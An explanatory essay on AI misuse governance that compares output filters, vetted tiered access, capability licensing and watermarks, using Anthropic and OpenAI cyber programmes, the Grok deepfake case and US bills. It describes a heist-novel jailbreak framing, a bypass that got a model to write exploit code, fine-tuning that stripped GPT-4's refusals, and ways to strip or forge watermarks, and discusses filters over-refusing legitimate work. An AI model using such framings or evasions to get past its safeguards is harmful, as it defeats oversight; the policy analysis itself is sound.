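# Licensing AI by capability, tracing its outputs and watermarking them, as alternatives to content moderation

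## Filtering outputs, controlling access and marking outputs

Companies that run AI models have two broad ways to prevent misuse. They can check each request and answer, and block any that look harmful. Or they can control who may use which of a model's abilities, record that use, and mark the model's outputs so that investigators can trace them later. Most companies started by checking requests and answers, and public debate about AI misuse still tends to focus on what a chatbot should refuse to say. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, were also running programmes that give only vetted people access to their models' hacking abilities.

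### Hosted models, output filters and jailbreaks

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. If the developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's involvement. A hosted model stays on the developer's own servers, and people send it requests over the internet through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), usually after logging in to an account.

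The developer can check a user's account, keep records of its use and close it if necessary. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The user can work with the model but never has a copy to alter. The developer can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

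An output filter is software that blocks or reroutes a request or an answer because of what it contains. Despite the name, much of the filtering is applied to requests. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes checking requests, for example for sensitive keywords, and using a classifier (a program trained to sort content into categories) to assess answers. It also gives an example of how coarse filters were at the time. DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat because it might break the content policy.

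Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes how developers combine these refusals with filters around the model and marks on its outputs that help people review incidents.

A jailbreak is a request worded to get past the filter or the trained refusal. For example, someone who asks how to open a stranger's front door and gets a refusal might ask for the same information in a chapter of a heist novel, with a locksmith explaining each step to an apprentice.

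### The chain from testing to tracing

The alternative shifts attention from the wording of a request to the model and the person using it. In full it is a chain of seven steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests the model for what it can do in risky fields such as hacking or biology.
2. The results place the model at a capability level, a band with rules attached. Where nobody has good tests, a stand-in such as training compute (the amount of calculation that went into building the model) can set the band.
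3. A customer who wants the restricted abilities passes an identity check, which banks call "know your customer".
4. The customer makes a usage declaration, a statement of what they will use the model for.
5. The developer logs the use: which account asked for what, and when.
6. The developer marks the outputs. The mark may be a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find, or a provenance record, signed data attached to the file that gives its origin and editing history.
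7. If harm follows, an investigator works back from the output to the model, and from the model's logs to the account.

Anderljung and Hazell combined most of these measures in one paper. They wanted developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities before deciding how to release it, to check users against lists of known scammers and sanctioned organisations, and to be able to trace text to its source if police had a warrant. They suggested tracing text with either a watermark or a database of everything the model has written, which could be searched for a match. They conceded that the database raises privacy concerns, requires a lot of computing and sometimes produces false matches.

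Shevlane had already described two ways a developer could try to keep its language model from giving medical diagnoses. It could try to remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Vetting also allows tiered access, in which some users of a model get different capabilities or weaker filters, depending on how the developer vetted them.

The steps depend on each other. Without an identity check, a log may lead only to a throwaway email address. If a watermark identifies only the model, an investigator can find the company that runs it, but can trace the output to a user only if the company kept logs.

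### One request under both regimes

In a hypothetical case, a security tester works for a company that runs a booking system for hospitals. A scanning tool has reported a flaw in the company's own software that might let an outsider read patient records. Such tools raise many false alarms, so the tester wants to confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw before pulling engineers off other work. The tester asks a hosted model for a short program that would trigger the flaw on a test copy of the system.

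An output filter alone can't distinguish the tester from a burglar, because everything that makes the tester's request innocent (the job, the employer's permission, the test copy) is either missing from the text or is a claim that a burglar could type just as easily. A strict filter blocks them both, and a loose one gives them both the program. Faced with a strict filter, the tester will probably reword the request until something gets through, so an honest professional ends up jailbreaking the model. In describing its plans for Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest cyber models, Anthropic called it a major challenge to build safeguards strong and precise enough for a field with both helpful and destructive uses.

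Now suppose the developer controls access and, after testing the model, has put its hacking skills in a restricted band. The tester's employer has already applied for an account in that band, proved that it is a real company, described its security work and agreed to let the developer keep records. The same request now goes through, and the developer logs it. If the program later turned up in a break-in at another company, the developer could use the logs to trace it to the employer's account and close the account. A burglar with no approved account still meets the strict filter. To get further, the burglar has to steal a login or defeat the identity check with an invented company.

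The details of that application come from a real scheme, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which in its October 2026 form has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers confirming a vulnerability, and the company aims to decide on applications for it within two days. Developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations, with a limit of 75 approved users each. If the tester had worked for an outside firm hired by the hospital company, that firm would have needed a further approval to use the model on a client's systems.

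This programme still filters outputs. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns approved users that its safeguards will still block some permitted work. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which the level of access affects what the model will answer. Tiered access as companies practise it is therefore largely an output filter with different settings for different people. Access control and output filtering are competing options for the main safeguard, but a developer can use both.

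Watermarking helps least in the tester's story. A short program has little room for a hidden watermark, and an intruder can use the program without leaving a copy for anyone to examine. Watermarks are more useful for things that people publish or hand in, such as photographs, songs and essays.

### How marks fail

Removal means changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark, while the content stays usable. For example, a student might have a chatbot write an essay that carries a watermark in its choice of words, then run it through a second program that rephrases every sentence. This keeps the essay's argument but may destroy the watermark. Ordinary handling, such as cropping a picture and saving it again at lower quality, can do similar damage. Robustness is how well a watermark survives both deliberate removal and ordinary handling.

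Spoofing, or forgery, means adding a mark to content that should not have it. For example, if a genuine photograph showed a mayor taking an envelope of cash, a friend of the mayor could add the watermark of a well-known image generator, and the mayor's office could then dismiss the picture as AI-made. Someone could also use spoofing to attribute vile writing to a company whose model never produced it.

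Detectors also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. In a false positive, the detector reports a mark where none was placed, as when a student writes an essay alone and its word choices happen to resemble the watermark's pattern. In a false negative, the detector misses a mark that was placed. Someone can cause this deliberately by removing the watermark, but it can also happen because the essay is only a paragraph long. Anderljung and Hazell noted that a text watermark of this sort needs a long enough passage to be detectable.

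A detector's false positive rate matters more when more of the people it checks are honest. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 200 are watermarked, with a detector that catches 90% of watermarked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 180 watermarked essays and 98 unmarked ones, so more than a third of the students under suspicion did nothing wrong, despite the low error rate. The university can require a stronger signal before it accuses anyone, but then it will miss more of the watermarked essays.

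### Licences and moderation

The word "licence" causes confusion in this debate because most software developers take it to mean a copyright licence, which sets the terms on which an owner lets other people copy and use a work. Some of these terms also restrict conduct. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Responsible AI License, under which a developer can put a model online for anyone to download and still limit what they may use it for. Such a licence is distributed with the file, and enforcement depends on the owner discovering a breach and acting on it.

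A capability licence is permission to release or use a model, required or not depending on the model's capability level. It is more like a pilot's licence than a licence to copy software. A regulator might grant one to a developer that wants to release a powerful model, or a developer might grant one to a customer. A model can need both kinds of licence, because permission to copy its files doesn't establish that its capabilities are safe to release.

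"Moderation" is just as ambiguous. A social platform moderates what its users post by removing offending items and perhaps suspending the users who posted them. A model's developer can moderate with an output filter, which acts before anything is posted but only on the developer's own model. Capability licensing is an alternative to moderation by developers, but platforms would still have to remove posts.

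The distinction is less clear when one service both generates and hosts content, as with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. News outlets reported that Grok was producing sexualised fake images of real people, including minors, at users' request. X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that takedowns remove one image at a time but leave the ability to make more, and that blocking by country is also inadequate because an image made abroad can circulate in the victim's country within minutes. The argument seems right for this case, where almost nobody defends the use, but it helps less with the tester's request, where the same ability has a use worth protecting.

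### Origins

In January 2022, Shevlane named the practice of controlling access to AI models "structured access". The early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear that an open release would feed mass-produced disinformation. Shevlane left legal licences aside. They became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called this proposal the centrepiece of the testimony. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discussed licences for deploying the most capable models and potentially for developing them. That month,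 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary pledges at the White House, including one on watermarking, and eight more signed in September.

In the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promised to add provenance data, watermarks or both to audio and visual content, but made no equivalent promise for text. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user, so the pledge did not require companies to make misuse traceable to a person.

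Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Watermarking and provenance scored highest of the eight pledges, with an average of 92.2%, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models satisfied the pledge automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still the highest for any pledge. The scores are based on the companies' own public documents, so a high score is not evidence that a watermark survives attempts to remove it.

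Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". OpenAI instead controlled access through its own company policy. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described how, in April 2026, the company was shifting its approach to cyber risk by putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

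## The argument for controlling access instead of outputs

The argument for making access control the main safeguard has five premises:

1. The same output can protect people or harm them, so its content does not reveal what the user intends.
2. Filters that judge content therefore block legitimate work and still let some misuse through.
3. Few enough people need the riskiest capabilities that a developer can vet them.
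4. Developers can control the points at which people reach those capabilities.
5. Marks on outputs let investigators trace the misuse that slips through.

The complaint about filters (premises 1 and 2) could be right even if the promises about the alternative (premises 3 to 5) are not.

### What a request reveals about intent

A security tester and a burglar could send the same request for opposite reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer or from someone who stole the code.

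Developing vaccines and drugs sometimes requires working with dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap between dangerous and legitimate work and make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

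Even requests that look plainly harmful can be legitimate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts security requests into benign, ambiguous and clearly dangerous. Its example of a clearly dangerous request is building an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence to get deeper into a system. But some people do this work for a living, with the permission of the system's owner. Anthropic permits exploit development in its Red Team Access tier, and OpenAI trained a specialist model partly to build exploit chains for vetted users.

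The premise has limits. Some requests do reveal the user's intent, and Anthropic bars any that state a malicious one, whatever the user's tier. A series of requests also reveals more than a single one. Someone who asks for flaws in one company's software, then for a way past its login page, then for a way to delete its access records looks much less like a developer fixing bugs, though a hired penetration tester might ask for all three. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. So the premise is strongest for single requests, and in fields where defenders have to practise attacking.

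### One model with two sets of filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are a good case for judging the drawbacks of filters because they share the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5 and at first offered it to the cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing.

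At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters diverted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people never ask about viruses or exploits, so the average could be low even if the filters often diverted the biologists and security staff who do. If those specialists accounted for 4% of sessions, a filter could divert all of their sessions and the average would still be below 5%. The figure also doesn't distinguish justified diversions from mistaken ones.

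Biologists did fare about that badly. Anthropic later explained that it had set the launch filter to block almost all biology queries because the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The company uses the term "safety margin" for blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than in any earlier launch.

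In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and biology diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Users asking about symptoms or lab results could expect far fewer diversions. The classifier still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

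This update shows that filters can avoid blocking some legitimate questions. If a filter stops a patient from asking about a blood test, it is too crude, and engineers can improve it. The argument for vetting people rests only on cases like a virologist's, where the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons, and better rules can't determine whether the person asking is honest.

Security professionals have had similar trouble. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described running into Claude's new guardrails that April. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) put numbers on the problem. Daybreak is the company's programme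 for vetted defenders, and has a Blue tier for general security work and a Red tier for advanced attack research. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
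| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the completion rate barely changed because the model itself still refused. OpenAI had to train a different model to serve its most specialised users. Trained refusals therefore have the same weakness as filters, because they also depend on a request's content. But the test used unusually aggressive requests, so the 1.5% figure doesn't show how the public model handles everyday security work.

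Filtering does more damage when users don't know about it. A researcher who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may build on it, while a security tester who is refused can at least apply for wider access or try another tool. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a limit on its help with developing advanced language models, and at first did not tell users when the limit applied. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

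### What gets past the filters

There is less evidence that serious misuse gets through. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

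Within three days of the launch, however, the US government had learned of a bypass found by researchers at Amazon, and it ordered restrictions on both models. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic investigated and found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Although the filter had failed, an attacker would have gained nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

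Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The argument against filters predicts this trade-off, in which closing a gap that had exposed little inconveniences honest programmers.

Better engineering can reduce the trade-off but probably can't eliminate it. Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge every output by its meaning, and that users can also assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces. Anthropic also thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible, and aims instead to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. So the second premise's claim that filters will leak is right, but the Fable 5 evidence gives little reason to think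 the leaks are large. The premise's other claim, that filters harm legitimate work, is better supported.

### Doubts about vetting, access points and marks

Far more people need to find software bugs than need to test the defences of a power grid. Anyone who writes software that connects to the internet has a reason to look for security flaws in it, and an AI company can't vet all of those people closely. Anthropic limits Specialized Access, its tier for high-risk testing of critical systems, to 25 approved users per organisation. Its lowest tier has no default limit and admits individuals such as bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws.

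Controlling access works only while the capability stays on the developers' servers. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many models with strong hacking skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones.

As for marks, the people whom investigators most want to trace have the strongest reason to remove them.

### Grok and harm without a rare capability

The sexualised images that people made with Grok are a counterexample to the whole argument. Just Security pointed out that trivial prompts were enough to make them, so users needed no skill. The model needed no rare capability either, because altering a picture of a person is an ordinary function of an image generator.

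If X had needed a capability licence to offer Grok's image tool, an examiner looking for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology would have found none and approved the release. Identity checks might have deterred some users and helped the police find others, but a verified user could still have typed the same prompt. A usage declaration would have stopped only users who disclosed what they were doing.

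An output filter suits this case much better, because here the content reveals the harm. A filter can't detect whether the person in the picture has consented, but a developer can refuse all sexualised images of identifiable people with little disadvantage to anyone else. Just Security presents the case as a reason to regulate capabilities instead of content. But its concrete proposal is that X should apply worldwide the bans on certain prompts that it has in selected countries, and a ban on prompts is an output filter.

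Existing law also helped. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treated Grok as a system with safety duties under the Online Safety Act. Regulators could act quickly because they already accepted that such images were harmful.

Just Security extends the argument to other abilities, including writing malware. It argues that legitimate uses are a poor defence when the developer could take proportionate steps to reduce severe and foreseeable harm. Society, it notes, does not allow explosives in consumer products just because explosives have legitimate uses. But quarries do buy explosives, usually under licence, so the comparison supports vetting the users of hacking tools. Sexualised images of people who have not consented have no legitimate users to license.

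### Regulating uses or companies

Some critics of capability licences would regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to experiment. This works well in the Grok case, since a law against making or sharing such images applies whichever model produced them. It works less well against burglars or terrorists, who are already breaking the law and are usually caught only after they have done harm, which is too late if the harm is an engineered disease.

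Rules on use can also burden people who pose no danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The bill, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could affect a person's access to things such as jobs, loans or healthcare. It defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that users could detect a fault that a model acquires in training, such as a tendency to deceive.

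According to a Fortune article (2026), a regulator could certify a model as safe only by anticipating every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools that do not yet exist. The article proposed continuous evaluation in real-world use instead of one-off capability tests, and compared this to how governments regulate driving and medicine. Drivers and doctors also need licences, so the comparison does not count against licensing. But the objection to one-off tests is serious for any scheme that fixes a model's capability level before release.

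Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models, because companies change more slowly. The law could, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose applying the law only once a model shows a dangerous ability, because developers would then have a reason not to look for one.

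They also point to dangers that no test of a single model would find. A spy might steal a company's training methods, or an insider might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might own one model that can carry out long tasks by itself and another, much weaker, that contains the information needed to make a biological weapon, and the two might be dangerous only when used together. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after producing it.

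This proposal determines which companies a regulator supervises, but not what those companies must do to prevent misuse. A regulator could order a covered company to check identities, filter outputs or both. The proposal is therefore an alternative to capability licences for deciding which developers the law covers, but it is compatible with tiered access. It would not cover a small firm that built an image generator for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because they aim to address only the new risks from the most advanced systems, and because distributing child sexual abuse material is, as they note, already a crime.

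### Whether access control replaces filters

So far, companies have mostly used access control alongside filtering, and they tend to lift filters one field at a time. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry filters for approved researchers and leave the cybersecurity filters in place. OpenAI reduced refusals for vetted defenders through Trusted Access for Cyber but continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

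Daybreak Red comes closest to replacing output controls with access controls. Its model completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so OpenAI relies on identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations for much of the protection. From September 2026 it also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key. But *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of a newer specialist model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, still lists blocking high-risk activity among the safeguards.

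Filters and trained refusals remain the main barrier for everyone without an approved account. Vetting may make the public filter stricter, because a developer that can offer virologists and penetration testers separate access has less reason to worry about blocking them. A stricter filter then blocks more people who have a good reason to ask but no approved account. In the summer of 2026, people in that position included most professional biologists, because Fable 5 diverted their requests and Anthropic's planned biology programme had room for only a small number of researchers.

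## Licences tied to capability level

A capability licence can permit a developer to train or release a model, or a customer to use one. Other industries already split permission into stages. In the United States, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a nuclear reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats this as one precedent for AI, where a government could separately control training, the publication of weights and access through an API.

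### Who grants each permission

A licence to train would have to come from a government. The argument for requiring one is that a model can do damage before its release, for example if a thief copies the weights or the company's own staff give it work it handles badly. But a regulator who decides before training has no model to test, and can judge only by the size of the planned training run and the developer's record.

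A finished model can be tested before release. In the United States the developer formally decides whether the results are good enough, but in 2026 the government gained an informal say. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, described this as formalising government approval for public releases. The Commerce Department had also just used export controls to restrict two Claude models, so companies had good reason to cooperate. But there was no published test for a company in OpenAI's position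 to pass and no statutory deadline for the government to respond.

Developers normally decide who may use their models, as in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) want public bodies to set the terms instead, so that access would no longer depend on each company's policy.

### Training compute as a stand-in

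The easiest way to set a capability level is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and puts extra duties on the developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until the Trump administration revoked it. Neither rule is a licence, because a developer that exceeds the threshold has to do more paperwork and testing but doesn't have to wait for permission.

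A common rule of thumb shows where these lines fall. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the revoked American one.

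A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, which makes compute the only practical trigger for a licence to train. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a small model can be highly capable, as o1-mini showed. Toh and Jain add that the relation between compute and capability changes as training methods improve. They would let a high compute figure raise a model's level but never treat a low one as proof that the model is safe.

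### Capability tests and OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Tests measure the danger more directly. An examiner might check whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon or can break into a network on its own. Toh and Jain think such tests should carry the most weight in deciding which models count as frontier systems. They trust ordinary benchmarks less, because the questions leak into training data and the best models soon all score near the top.

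The most prominent capability threshold in 2026 was one that a company, OpenAI, set for itself in its Preparedness Framework, which defines levels of risk in several fields. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, as saying that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". In testing, Astra had discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them.

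The cyber rating, the highest OpenAI had ever given a model, delayed the launch but did not stop it. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and a version with stricter filters to everyone else. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and chosen the consequences itself. The delay suggests that the company took the rating seriously, but a regulator with the same results might have refused the release.

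All such tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a test network is plainly able to, but one that fails may have been given too little time or the wrong instructions. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues for new kinds of testing because researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but can't yet tell when they have tested enough to call it safe.

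### Toh and Jain's four ratings

Toh and Jain try not to depend on any single measure. They sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may download its models anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations can use, and only through a hosted service that logs everything.

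Each system gets a rating of 1, 2 or 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

The autonomy scale used in the rating runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed. From level 3, where a system works for long periods with delegated authority, autonomy pushes it towards Tier 3 even if its test scores suggest Tier 2. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer can't get a powerful hacking model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

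The maximum rule is hard to game, but it covers a wide range of systems. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation, finance or other high-stakes fields in Tier 3. On a literal reading, a small model that helps an airline schedule maintenance would need the same controls as a frontier model, and its developer couldn't publish the weights.

They also write the permitted breadth of access, X, as a number between 0 (nobody) and 1 (anonymous download by anyone), with the limit

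X ≤ B(C, A, D, S).

B can't rise as capability, autonomy or stakes rise, and it can't fall as demonstrated safety rises. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. The notation states the principle exactly, but Toh and Jain give no values for B. A regulator would still have the hard task of deciding how much access a given test score justifies.

### How a level changes after release

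A licence granted at release is based on the model as it ran that day, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how capability increasingly comes from what happens after release.

One source is longer reasoning and repeated attempts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model writes a working exploit in 2% of its attempts. An examiner who tries a few times will probably conclude that it can't write one. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the attacker can find the working exploit by testing them all. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model does more computing when it answers. That is a tenth of the training compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

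Tools have a similar effect. A model that can only describe an attack becomes more dangerous when a developer connects it to a command line, gives it a memory and lets it retry after each failure. Its training compute doesn't change, because nobody has retrained it.

Further training can also change a model's abilities or remove its refusals. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model on their own examples. OpenAI can at least detect such training and close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of the change.

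Lawmakers have only partly addressed changes that make a model more capable after its initial training. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts the compute used in any later "substantial modification" towards its 10^26 threshold. That would cover heavy retraining, but not longer reasoning or added tools, which use no training compute. A licence could instead set conditions on how a model runs, such as a cap on compute per task or a new test whenever the developer adds a powerful tool.

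Ansari rated twenty methods for monitoring or controlling models in use and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial service. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed on five), and Ansari assumed that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the methods adequate against a state that runs its own models.

### What the proposals would license

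Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues paired the licences they discussed in 2023 with safety standards, registration and reporting, so that a regulator would have enough information to make decisions. US politics then moved away from licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that worried about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Some in Congress kept trying, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have made developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

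By December 2026 Congress had three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also set out a plan in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2".

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they can refuse |
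|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) | Potentially dangerous capabilities | A licensing authority | Deployment, perhaps development |
| Toh and Jain | Highest of four ratings | An independent evaluation body | Access wider than the tier allows |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 training operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use, for a limited time |
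| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned internal or external use of a frontier model | Commerce Secretary | Release, and growth in capability beyond set limits |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier development | Government | Risky training |

Of the three bills, only MONITOR is a licensing law in the ordinary sense. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, and it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under FRONTIER, a developer may release a model unless the government steps in. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow, because a model awaiting review would stay off the market under MONITOR but could be released under FRONTIER.

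The July text of FRONTIER would have the Commerce Department license inspectors, called "independent verification organisations", according to a Section-by-Section Summary (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

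The bill also defines the danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk has to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the danger is that a model helps someone make a weapon, the help counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. The Amazon bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, since other public models could do the same things. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would make a less useful one fail.

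Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. The existing federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to keep growth in their models' capabilities within stated bounds and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a power comes close to a licence to train, and so does Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block risky training runs. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

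The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI announced Astra a little over two months after GPT-5.6.

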